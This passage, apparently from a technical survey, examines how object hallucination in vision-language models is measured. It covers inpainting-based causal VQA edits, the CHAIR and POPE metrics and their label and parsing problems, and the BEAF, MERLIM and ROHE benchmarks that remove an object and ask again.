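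since only the first copy contains a keyboard. In one photograph, the copy without the keyboard scored 4.67 and the copy that had a keyboard but no monitors scored 1.99. Across all 80 kinds of object, the classifier broke the rule in 34% of cases when the researchers used the lowest score among the copies that still had the object, and in 24% when they used the average. For computer mice, the figure on the stricter count was above 90%, although the classifier was very accurate on ordinary photographs of them.

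This comparison pairs an edit that should not change the answer with one that should. Both copies are inpainted, so general damage from editing can't easily explain why the wrong copy scores higher.

The same study tested a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed the labeling of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. Removing a plant changed the labeling of its pot in half of the images, often to "trash can". Shetty and colleagues call this change harmless because an empty pot looks like a trash can. Unedited photographs supported the result for cars. The overlap between the predicted and the true sidewalk was 0.67 in photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. Editing artifacts can't explain that gap, but streets without cars may differ in other ways.

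### How *Towards Causal VQA* chose its edits

Agarwal and colleagues extended this to questions, using the photographs of VQA v2, in which the 80 MSCOCO kinds of object are already outlined. They made their invariant edits as follows:

1. Match the words in the question and answer to the 80 kinds. "Lady", "kid" and "he" all count as "person", and "furniture" counts as "chair".
2. Treat every object in the photograph that the question and answer do not mention as removable.
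3. Skip an object if its largest instance covers 10% or more of the image, since the inpainting program distorts images when it has to fill large holes.
4. Skip it if it overlaps the objects in the question too much. The overlap score is |M_target ∩ M_QA| / |M_QA|, where the M's are slightly widened masks, and it must be below 10%.
5. Keep only questions to which all ten annotators gave the same answer.
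6. Erase every instance of the object and fill the gaps with the inpainting network from *Adversarial Scene Editing*.

This produced about 377,000 edited image-question pairs, 108,239 of them for testing. The size limit was cautious compared with other work. Shetty and colleagues had allowed objects covering up to 30% of the image, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) allows 1.5% to 20%. The overlap limit appears to have mattered little, since the models changed almost as many answers when Agarwal and colleagues kept only the edits with no overlap.

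Step 2 is the weakest. It assumes that an object is irrelevant if nobody mentions it, but "Is the street busy?" mentions no cars, and erasing them could change the answer. The main safeguard was a human check, in which three annotators looked at 4,960 edited images, each with its question and original answer, and judged whether the answer was still correct. All three agreed that it was for 91% of the images. At least one called the answer wrong in about 4% of cases and ambiguous in about 6%.

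The sample came only from edits after which at least one model changed its answer. Bad edits should be more common there than in the whole set, so 91% probably understates the overall quality of the edits. This is also the right group to check, because these cases count against the models. But the annotators saw the expected answer, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

### Three kinds of flip

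The three models in the test were typical of their time. CNN+LSTM simply combines image features with an encoding of the question, SAAA adds attention to parts of the image, and SNMN breaks the question into subtasks. Agarwal and colleagues called any changed answer a flip and sorted the flips by whether the answer was right before and after the edit:

| Invariant edits | CNN+LSTM (%) | SAAA (%) | SNMN (%) |
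|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on original images | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| All flips | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

SNMN was the most consistent, although SAAA was more accurate. In one right-to-wrong flip, the edit removed the ball from a soccer field and all three models changed their answer to "tennis". In a wrong-to-right flip, the models got the color of a balloon right after the edit removed a pink umbrella. In another, they correctly answered that there was no cat only after the edit removed some dogs. The last case resembles object hallucination, but the models may have mistaken the dogs for cats.

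Wrong-to-right flips are interesting because a clumsy edit can easily make a right answer wrong but seems unlikely to correct a wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often such flips would happen by chance. CNN+LSTM, which could choose among 3,000 answers, was wrong on 39.8% of the original images. If the edits only changed its answers at random, it would go from wrong to right in about 0.013% of cases (39.8% × 1/3,000). The actual rate was 6.9%, about 500 times higher, and they concluded that the model had been relying on the removed object.

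But this calculation assumes that a disturbed model is equally likely to choose any of the 3,000 answers. A model that changes a wrong "yes" will almost always change it to "no", which is right. Yes-or-no questions probably made up most of the test, because it kept only questions with unanimous answers. In *Visual Question*, Gurari and Grauman (2016) found that all ten annotators agreed on 54% of yes-or-no questions in the first VQA dataset, 35% of number questions and 22% of the rest. Given how common each type was, about 57% of the unanimous questions were yes-or-no.

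A fairer comparison is the share of changed wrong answers that became right. In the table, this is 66% for CNN+LSTM, 64% for SAAA and 69% for SNMN. If 57% of these changes were on yes-or-no questions, those alone would account for most of the corrections. On the other questions, only about 15% to 28% of the changed answers would need to be right to reach these totals. That is plausible for a model that scores two answers almost equally and switches to its second choice. The estimate is rough, since VQA v2 has a different mix of questions and models change their answers more often on some types than on others. Still, the wrong-to-right changes mainly show that the answers were unstable, and don't prove that the models were relying on the removed objects.

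The study lacked a control edit of similar size to something unrelated to the question. Agarwal and colleagues found that the size of the erased object made little difference. CNN+LSTM's right-to-wrong flips were about 7% for the smallest objects and 8.7% for those close to the size limit. This counts against the idea that large, visibly flawed repairs caused the flips, but we would also expect it from a model whose answers can be changed by any small disturbance.

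Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, ran such a control on five newer models. The models changed their answers after 76% to 96% of the edits that altered the correct answer. After edits of the same size in irrelevant regions, Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer 2% of the time, three other models 18% to 25% and GPT-5-mini 40%. If a model changed its answers as often as GPT-5-mini did after irrelevant edits, a flip rate of 17.9% would not show that it had responded to the object's removal. Vankadaru and DuTell made a similar comparison in their study of unusual images. In ten of eleven models, degrading the unexpected object weakened the preference for the correct word more than degrading the rest of the image did.

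### Removing one object from a count

For their covariant edits, Agarwal and colleagues chose counting questions and erased one instance of the counted object. They used only photographs where the annotators' answer matched the number of outlined objects, and erased only instances that did not overlap the others. If a model answered n before the edit, it should answer n − 1 afterward, and any other answer counted as a flip. By this measure, CNN+LSTM was inconsistent on 81% of the edits, SAAA on 78% and SNMN on 79%.

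Models that had counted n objects correctly failed to count n − 1 after at least about 60% of edits. Right-to-wrong flips made up 29% to 32% of all edits, and the models were consistent on 19% to 22%. The failure rate would be about 60% if every consistent pair was also correct, and higher if some were not. Agarwal and colleagues put it at more than 75%, but their figures include cases in which the first count was already wrong.

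"Flip" is also misleading here, because a model can be credited with one for keeping the same answer. A model that always answers "2" is inconsistent on every edit. When an edit reduces three dogs to two, the model gets a wrong-to-right flip, although its answer did not depend on the image.

Today's best models are much better at such updates. In the counting part of *VisualFLIP*, which consists mostly of generated puzzles, GPT-5.5 answered both images correctly in 86% of pairs and GPT-4o in 13%. Strong expectations about a number still lead to errors. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) changed the number of parts on familiar things, producing rabbits with four ears and animals with three legs. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave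 the usual number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22% to 36% of the time when there was an extra one. Reasoning was off in these tests, but turning it on for four models raised accuracy on the altered images by only about four percentage points.

### Training on the edited images

Agarwal and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the edits. Adding all the invariant edits to the ordinary training data reduced flips only slightly, from 17.2% to 16.1% for CNN+LSTM and from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA, which lost a point of accuracy. The counting edits had a larger effect, lowering inconsistency from 84% to 51% for CNN+LSTM and from 78% to 46% for SAAA, while accuracy fell by about one point. Some of this gain may come from the models learning to associate traces of inpainting with lower counts.

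Training on both kinds of edit kept accuracy about the same but lowered CNN+LSTM's counting inconsistency only to 60%. The invariant edits may have taught the model to ignore changes that should have altered its answer, although they also made counting edits a smaller share of the training data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this kind of conflict in handwritten-digit classifiers. One classifier was guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change below a certain size. The researchers made changes within that size by hand, some of which turned one digit into another for human viewers, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the resulting images.

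Questions beginning "is there a" come closest in this study to testing object hallucination. On these questions, fine-tuning on invariant edits reduced flips from 13.3% to 10.8% for CNN+LSTM, from 8.8% to 7.5% for SAAA and from 8.8% to 7.8% for SNMN. All of these edits removed something else from the scene and left the object in the question unchanged.

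## Polling questions about absent objects in unedited photographs

Most tests of object hallucination use unedited photographs. The best known, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions about objects absent from a photograph, including some that usually appear in similar scenes. Its designers chose questions because the older method, counting invented objects in captions, gave unstable results.

### Counting invented objects in captions

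Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the older method, CHAIR. It has two forms:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

One captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects was invented, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. It still scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to captions written by people, while a caption that left out the bench scored 0.54.

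To calculate CHAIR, a program searches each caption a model writes for the names of the 80 MSCOCO object categories and their synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the photograph or people mentioned it in their own captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave many objects out of captions, and the annotators outlined dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables".

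Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from models of the time mentioned an absent object. The rate rose for most models when the test captions paired objects that had not appeared together in training, in one case from 15.4% to 21.3%. Another model's caption for a picture of a plate of broccoli included a fork that was not there. A language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, but an image classifier did not have it among its main predictions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the models that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this kind, which suggests that they relied on language priors.

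CHAIR works less well for vision-language models, whose captions vary much more in length. Li and colleagues asked mPLUG-Owl for "a short caption" and found absent objects in 25% of its captions. When they asked for "a brief description", the figure was 77%, and the average length rose from 36 words to 99. The change of wording also reversed the ranking of two other models on CHAIRi. A model can also get a good score by mentioning very little. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words, and fewer than 4% of them mentioned an absent object.

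### How POPE chooses its questions

POPE stands for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Instead of searching a caption for objects, it names one and asks whether it is there. Li and colleagues built the main version as follows:

1. Choose 500 MSCOCO photographs at random from those with more than three labeled objects.
2. For each photograph, pick three objects that are present and ask "Is there a ... in the image?" about each. The correct answers are "yes".
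3. Pick three absent objects and ask the same question. The correct answers are "no".
4. Repeat step 3 with three different rules for picking the absent objects.

The random rule picks any three absent objects. The popular rule picks the three absent objects most common in the whole dataset. The adversarial rule picks the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. Each rule gives a setting of 3,000 questions. The questions about present objects are the same in all three settings, so any difference in score between the settings comes from the absent objects.

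Suppose a photograph shows an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl and a cup, and the dataset has 10,000 images. The adversarial rule needs to know how often each absent object appears with each of these four. The counts here are invented, and the last column simply adds them up:

| Absent object | Images with it | With an oven | With a refrigerator | With a bowl | With a cup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
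| Person | 4,500 | 60 | 70 | 150 | 300 | 580 |
| Chair | 1,200 | 80 | 70 | 160 | 250 | 560 |
| Bottle | 800 | 60 | 50 | 120 | 190 | 420 |
| Sink | 450 | 110 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 360 |
| Car | 1,250 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 25 | 38 |
| Surfboard | 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The adversarial questions would be about a person, a chair and a bottle, and the popular ones about a person, a car and a chair. A random question might be about the surfboard. The sink just misses the adversarial list, although it is the object most closely tied to kitchens. If the four present objects appear 2,110 times in the dataset between them, their co-occurrence counts would by chance sum to about 95 for the sink and 950 for the person. The sink appears with them almost four times as often as that, while the person appears with them less often than expected. The adversarial setting therefore tests a mixture of frequency and co-occurrence.

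### How POPE scores the answers

A "yes" is a true positive (TP) if the object is present and a false positive (FP), or false yes, if it is absent. A "no" is a true negative (TN) if the object is absent and a false negative (FN) if it is present. POPE reports five figures:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all questions
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "yes" answers that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of present objects that get a "yes"
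- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- yes ratio = (TP + FP) / all questions

In the adversarial setting, for example, InstructBLIP's results correspond to 1,400 correct and 669 false "yes" answers, and 831 correct and 100 false "no" answers. That gives an accuracy of 74.4%, a precision of 67.7%, a recall of 93.3%, an F1 of 78.5% and a yes ratio of 69.0%.

F1 is POPE's main score, but a model that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. POPE also reports the yes ratio, the share of questions a model answers with "yes", to identify such models.

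### The first results

Li and colleagues tested five models in 2023:

| Model | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, popular (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | F1, adversarial (%) | Yes ratio, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
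| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

The first three models answered "yes" to nearly every question, so their results provide almost no evidence about the effect of co-occurrence. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a kitchen photograph contains a surfboard, its "yes" for an absent sink can't be attributed to sinks being common in kitchens.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP did distinguish present objects from absent ones, and both did worst in the adversarial setting. Accuracy understates the decline because half the questions are the same in every setting. InstructBLIP wrongly answered yes for 16% of absent objects in the random setting, 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial setting. For MiniGPT-4, the figures were 27%, 46% and 50%. Most of MiniGPT-4's increase and about half of InstructBLIP's had therefore already appeared in the popular setting, where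 the absent objects were merely common.

Co-occurrence had a larger effect in a later test. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) used the same three rules on 994 images and added questions about color, material and shape. On questions about whether an object was present, InstructBLIP was 85.8% accurate in the random setting, 85.2% in the popular one and 75.2% in the adversarial one. A LLaVA model did better with popular objects than with random ones (84.6% against 80.9%), but fell to 74.6% in the adversarial setting. Frequency alone therefore did little harm, and accuracy fell sharply only with objects that usually accompany those in the picture.

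Pham and Schott also found that the bias towards "yes" was specific to questions about presence. In the random setting, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 93% of these but only 45% of questions about attributes. The bias therefore seems to depend on the type of question, much as "yes" was nearly always the right answer to "Is there a clock" in the first VQA dataset.

Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they tried four wordings of each test on LLaVA, CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while POPE's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. But LLaVA answered "yes" almost every time, which keeps F1 near 66.7% regardless of wording. Testing MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP would have shown more about stability. The claim that polling reflects what models put in their captions has better support. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 1,034 of the objects in the questions, and it answered "yes"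 when asked about 961 of them.

### POPE scores in 2026

The adversarial gap has persisted but is now smaller. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 in all three settings. Every model did worst in the adversarial setting, where F1 ranged from 80.0% to 85.2%, compared with 86.7% to 91.6% in the random setting. The difference between these two settings was 7.1 points for mPLUG-Owl2 but only 2.1 for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes for 3% of the random objects, 7% of the popular ones and 12% of the adversarial ones.

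Their main finding is that the score depends on how a program reads the answer. A language model's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and each of these with a space in front. LLaVA-1.5 always began its answer with a capitalized form preceded by a space. A program that compares the probabilities of the lowercase entries without a space is comparing two answers the model never gives. In the adversarial setting, this method misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". F1 fell from 82.2% to 76.1% and the yes ratio rose from 45% to 76%, although the model's answers had not changed.

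Adversarial scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 73.5% to 82.1% in the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the papers stated how it parsed the model's answers, so it is unclear how much of this spread comes from parsing rather than other settings. Five of the papers reported adversarial improvements of less than six points, which is smaller than the spread. A new method's gain over its own baseline may still be real, but scores from different papers are not comparable.

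The adversarial gap also varies between papers that test nominally the same model. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, always took LLaVA-1.5's most probable next token and got an accuracy of 89.6% in the random setting and 80.1% in the adversarial one, a gap of 9.5 points. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, drew tokens at random according to their probabilities and got 83.2% and 78.9%, a gap of 4.3 points. Random draws probably turned some right answers into wrong ones in both settings, which would narrow the gap.

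Chen and colleagues also ran CHAIR on the newer Qwen3-VL. Its 4-billion-parameter version mentioned an absent object in 28% of captions and the 8-billion version in 23%, compared with 54% for LLaVA-1.5. Part of this improvement comes from the Qwen3-VL captions mentioning fewer of the objects present. The two models' captions covered 55% and 47% of them, compared with 73% for LLaVA-1.5.

Researchers now use POPE largely to test ways of correcting older models. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used it on LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4, and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) used it on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. It separates newer models poorly. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gave 300 POPE questions to seven open models, and all scored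 between 94% and 98%. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, got 94%, the same as Gemma 3 and two points below the largest Qwen3-VL model. With only 300 questions, chance alone could produce a two-point difference.

### Wrong labels

POPE takes its correct answers from MSCOCO's labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the questions that POPE had marked "yes", 9.3% were about an object that was not there and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those marked "no", 1.7% were about an object that was there and 4.3% were ambiguous.

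Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from confusing similar objects, such as a scooter labeled as a motorcycle or parsley labeled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve objects that are easy to miss, like people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw, so some objects counted as hallucinated were in the picture. Wrong "no" labels are more common when the object is likely to be present. In the random setting, 0.3% of the "no" labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous, compared with 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial setting.

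The errors favored models that readily say "yes", since these got credit for the scooters and the parsley. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and ranked 17 models again by their average F1. The percentages in this table use the original labels:

| Model | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE | Yes ratio (%) | False yes, random (%) | False yes, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
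| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 54.0 | 4.0 | 24.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 52.8 | 3.2 | 23.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 43.7 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 41.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Only a few points of F1 separated first place from fourteenth on the original labels, so modest corrections were enough to rearrange the list.

In the random setting, the corrected labels roughly doubled most models' false "yes" answers. The extra ones came from the images with scooters and parsley, where motorcycles and broccoli are now labeled absent. These errors come from confusing similar objects and have little to do with co-occurrence.

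These lookalikes are the same in all three settings, so they cancel out when one setting's false yeses are subtracted from another's. Comparing that difference under the original and corrected labels gives an estimate of how much the label errors had inflated it. Ovis2-4B gave on average 93 more false yeses in the popular and adversarial settings than in the random one with the original labels, and about 53 more with the corrected labels. For Ovis2-8B and the two larger InternVL models, the excess shrank by a third to a half. The models still did worse with common and co-occurring objects, but label errors caused a good part of the original difference.

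Because of these errors, a perfect viewer would agree with only about 95% of the original labels in the random setting and 94% in the adversarial one, even if every ambiguous question were counted in its favor. Lan and colleagues report some scores of 96% to 98%, which are possible only if the sampled questions have cleaner labels than the rest or the models repeat the annotators' mistakes. Some papers, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), now use the corrected labels. Neuhaus and Hein point out that correcting the labels doesn't make the test much harder, and recommend adding DASH-B, a similar test with more difficult absent objects.

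### Why polling led to image editing

Even if all the labels were correct, a correct "yes" would not show that a model had recognized the object, since the model can give that answer by recognizing only the type of scene. Adversarial questions can catch such a model when an expected object is missing, but they can't show whether it recognized an object that was present, and questions about present objects make up half of every POPE score.

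Lan and colleagues show that this is a practical concern. The models they tested scored at or near 50% without an image, so POPE's balanced answers do protect it against pure language priors. But Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 lost only about three points when three-quarters of the image tokens were missing. The researchers also blacked out the exact pixels of the object in the question. The seven models had answered "yes" to 93% to 99% of these questions, and they still answered "yes" to 67% to 94%. A black silhouette can reveal what it covers, so this result alone is not strong evidence that the models relied on the rest of the picture. But when an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. The rest of the picture was apparently enough for many of these answers, though the models may still have used the object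 when it was visible.

The other difficulty is that POPE's present and absent objects differ in other ways besides presence. Its questions about one photograph may cover a chair that is there and a fork that is not. These objects have different names and training-data frequencies, and the fork is much smaller. A glance at a kitchen gives strong evidence that there is no surfboard but only weak evidence that there is no fork, since a fork could be lying behind a bowl. If adversarial objects tend to be smaller or easier to overlook than random ones, even a careful viewer with no co-occurrence prior would make more mistakes about them. The higher rate of missed objects in the adversarial labels suggests that human annotators also made more mistakes about them.

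Editing a photograph lets researchers ask whether a fork is present in the same scene before and after removing the fork. They can then score whether the answer changes after the removal, as well as whether each answer is right. An unchanged answer may still reflect a general tendency to say "yes".

If a model reports a fork in an unedited photograph of a table without one, the error can't be due to traces of editing, such as a smudge, a leftover shadow or a half-repainted handle. The adversarial gap is therefore useful independent evidence. If a model reported absent objects in edited images but hardly ever in unedited ones, the editing would be the first thing to suspect.

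## Removing an object and asking whether it is still there

In the BEAF benchmark, a model answers the same yes-or-no question about a photograph and a copy with the object in question removed. Moon and colleagues took 500 MSCOCO photographs from the split that POPE uses and made 1,727 edited copies, each with all objects of one kind removed. If a photograph shows three cups, the copy shows none, so the correct answer to "Is there a cup in this image?" changes from "yes" to "no".

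They traced the objects with a program called SAM (Segment Anything), because MSCOCO's own outlines are rough polygons that often leave part of an object uncovered. They chose LaMa to fill the holes because in their trials it removed objects better than diffusion models. When a copy still showed traces of the object, annotators repaired it by hand or discarded it.

Each photograph comes with roughly a dozen questions about both present and absent objects. For each edited copy, only one question concerns the removed object, so the answers to the others should stay the same.

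### Scoring the two answers together

When the question is about the removed object, the correct answers are "yes" before and "no" after. A model can therefore respond in four ways:

| Answer before | Answer after | Name in BEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True Understanding (TU) |
| No | Yes | Ignorance (IG) |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness, positive (SBp) |
| No | No | Stubbornness, negative (SBn) |

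Let N be the number of questions about removed objects, and n(yes, no) the number that a model answers with "yes" before and "no" after. Then

TU = 100 × n(yes, no) / N

IG = 100 × n(no, yes) / N

SBp = 100 × n(yes, yes) / N

SBn = 100 × n(no, no) / N.

Stubbornness is SBp + SBn. A fifth score, Indecision (ID), covers the questions about other objects:

ID = 100 × (questions about other objects whose answer changed) / (all questions about other objects).

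The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 had a True Understanding of 24.3%, an Ignorance of 0.2% and a Stubbornness of 72.0% + 3.5%. These add up to 100% because every pair of answers falls into exactly one of the four rows. Its Indecision of 6.4% is separate because it comes from different questions. Moon and colleagues combine True Understanding and 100 minus Indecision in a harmonic mean. A model that always answers "yes" has a perfect Indecision score of zero, but its harmonic mean is also zero because its True Understanding is zero.

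The same model answered 74.9% of all BEAF questions correctly. Accuracy can be this high when True Understanding is so low partly because only about 7% of the questions are about removed objects, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than seven points. Accuracy also credits each answer separately. On the questions about removed objects, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly for 96% of the original images and 28% of the edited copies, an average of 62%, but it was right about both versions only 24.3% of the time.

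A high rate of "yes" after a removal could simply mean that a model says "yes" to everything. To check this, one can estimate how often each model said "yes" about the *other* absent objects, using the precision and recall that Moon and colleagues report. The last column of the table gives these estimates:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | True Understanding (%) | "Yes" before removal (%) | "Yes" after removal (%) | "Yes" to other absent objects (%) |
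|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.9 | 24.3 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 30 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 71.5 | 11.1 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.7 | 32.6 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 21 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 82.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 51.9 | 14 |
| Shikra 7B | 84.5 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 31.6 | 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 69.1 | 24.6 | 96.7 | 72.1 | 39 |

All six models output "yes" for removed objects roughly two to four times as often as for other absent objects, so a general bias toward "yes" explains only some of these errors. The rest could occur because the scene still suits the removed object or because the edit left traces.

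Shikra did best by a wide margin. Its training included object locations, and Moon and colleagues suggest that information about where an object should be helps a model detect whether it is there. Shikra was also the most likely to answer "no", and across all of BEAF's questions it missed about 23% of the objects that were present.

The models failed most often on removed traffic lights, vases and remote controls. Moon and colleagues suspect that such objects are visually complex or rare in the training data. But these objects are also mostly small and usually found in particular settings, such as street corners or living rooms, so models that rely on co-occurrence would fail on them too.

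In one of their examples, a photograph showed a couch and a book, and Shikra correctly answered that there was a book. It answered that there was no book after they erased only the couch, and that there was one after they erased only the book. Its answers for this photograph therefore depended more on the couch than on the book. This is a single case, chosen for illustration, but only a test that removes several objects in turn could have found it.

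### Hidden hallucinations

Villa and colleagues built MERLIM to find hidden hallucinations, which are correct answers that a model repeats after the evidence for them is removed from the image, as in the tennis racquet example. An ordinary test counts such an answer as a success.

MERLIM is much larger than BEAF, with 31,373 edited images made from 4,183 MSCOCO photographs. But each edit erases a single object, so if a photograph has four chairs and an edit removes one, "chair" is still a correct answer. Hidden hallucinations can show up only in the 5,608 edited images, made from 3,037 originals, where the erased object was the only one of its category.

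The main task is to list the objects in an image, given an instruction that names none of them, such as "Itemize the things seen in the image". A program picks the nouns out of the model's reply and compares them with the labels. Precision, the share of these nouns that match something in the picture, fell on the edited images for every model, including GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary one in the comparison. It fell most, by 8 points on average, for the five kinds of model that had scored near or above 50% on the originals (InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, xGen-MM and InternLM-XComposer2-VL).

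Villa and colleagues conclude that hidden hallucinations account for part of the best models' lead. However, the drop in precision is an awkward measure of this, because precision can fall even when a model correctly leaves out the removed object. Suppose a model lists ten things in a photograph and five of them are there, so its precision is 50%. If one of the five is erased and the model repeats its list, precision falls to 4/10, or 40%. If the model leaves the erased object out, precision falls to 4/9, or 44%, because the five wrong items now make up more of the list. In this example, a model would lose almost 6 points if it always left out the erased object and 10 if it never did. An average loss of 8 points could therefore reflect a mixture of the two, and the exact proportions depend on how long the lists were.

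The arithmetic also makes it less surprising that the best models lost the most, because a model that seldom lists an object in the original image has little to lose when the object is removed. A more direct measure would be the share of objects named in the original that the model names again after their removal. BEAF's SBp provides this for yes-or-no questions.

MERLIM also includes yes-or-no questions about relations, such as "Does the child have a tennis racquet?" On the more plausible of its two question sets, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 62% on the original photographs to 25% on the edited ones. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%, and the model looks like the most reliable in the test.

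However, Villa and colleagues also asked each question in a negative form, like "Does the child not have a tennis racquet?" On the edited images, Qwen-VL-Chat got 5% of these right. Kosmos-2 did the reverse, getting 94% of the negative questions right and 4% of the positive ones. Nearly all the objects or relations in the questions were absent from the edited images, so the simplest explanation is that Qwen-VL-Chat said "no" to almost everything and Kosmos-2 said "yes". Qwen-VL-Chat's high score on the positive questions is therefore weak evidence of what it saw in the images.

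These biases depend on the type of question. The 13B version of InstructBLIP correctly answered 71% of the positive relation questions on edited images but only 12% of the negative ones, so it too leaned towards "no". But in BEAF it answered "yes" for 85% of the objects that were no longer there. This fits Pham and Schott's finding that the bias towards "yes" was specific to questions about presence.

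### Repeating the test on other images

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, made a larger set of matched pairs called ROHE. They used LaMa to erase objects that were the only one of their kind in an MSCOCO validation photograph. They then checked the results by hand and kept the 5,504 pairs where the erasure left no trace of the object and a person could tell that it was absent.

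ROHE reports two scores for the question "Is there a/an ... in the image?" One is the share of originals that get a "yes". The other, acc+, is the share of pairs in which the model is right about both images, which is the same as True Understanding. He and colleagues tested 13 open models, including these:

| Model | Right about the original (%) | Right about both (%) | Both, animals (%) | Both, appliances (%) |
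|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 13B | 99.2 | 9.3 | 27.6 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 99.9 | 27.5 | 58.2 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 99.8 | 39.2 | 74.6 | 12.5 |
| SPHINX-1k | 98.3 | 53.7 | 84.8 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 98.5 | 58.8 | 88.3 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 95.9 | 67.1 | 88.3 | 43.6 |
| Monkey-Chat | 86.0 | 68.2 | 91.2 | 55.3 |

Most of these models recognized nearly every object that was present, so a test using only the original images would have found very few errors in their answers. Monkey-Chat has the highest score for getting both images right, but it missed 14% of the visible objects. LLaVA-1.6 34B scored one point lower and missed only 4%. The better choice between them depends on whether missing an object or inventing one does more harm.

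The gap between animals and appliances is large for every model. This is consistent with co-occurrence causing the errors, since a kitchen strongly suggests MSCOCO appliances such as ovens, refrigerators and sinks, whereas a lawn or a sofa is only weak evidence of a dog. But animals are also often the main subject of a photograph, and an empty space in the middle of the picture may be easier to notice than a missing toaster. Comparing objects of equal size and prominence would help to separate these explanations.

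He and colleagues offer another explanation for the overall result, which is that models are trained on which objects are in an image and rarely on which are absent. This would explain why models generally tend not to answer "no", but not why the same model detects a missing cat much more often than a missing oven, unless something about the scene also matters.

Two other benchmarks cover the object with a patch instead of painting in a background. For POPEv2, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, put a black patch over one object in each of 500 MSCOCO training photographs, most of which would have been in the models' training data. The Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH), by Yang and colleagues, contains about 800 images with a covered object. They located each object with GroundingDINO, a program that finds objects by name, and covered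 what it found. They repeated this until the program detected nothing more, because one pass often leaves an edge showing.

All four benchmarks include LLaVA-1.5, so its false yes rates can be compared:

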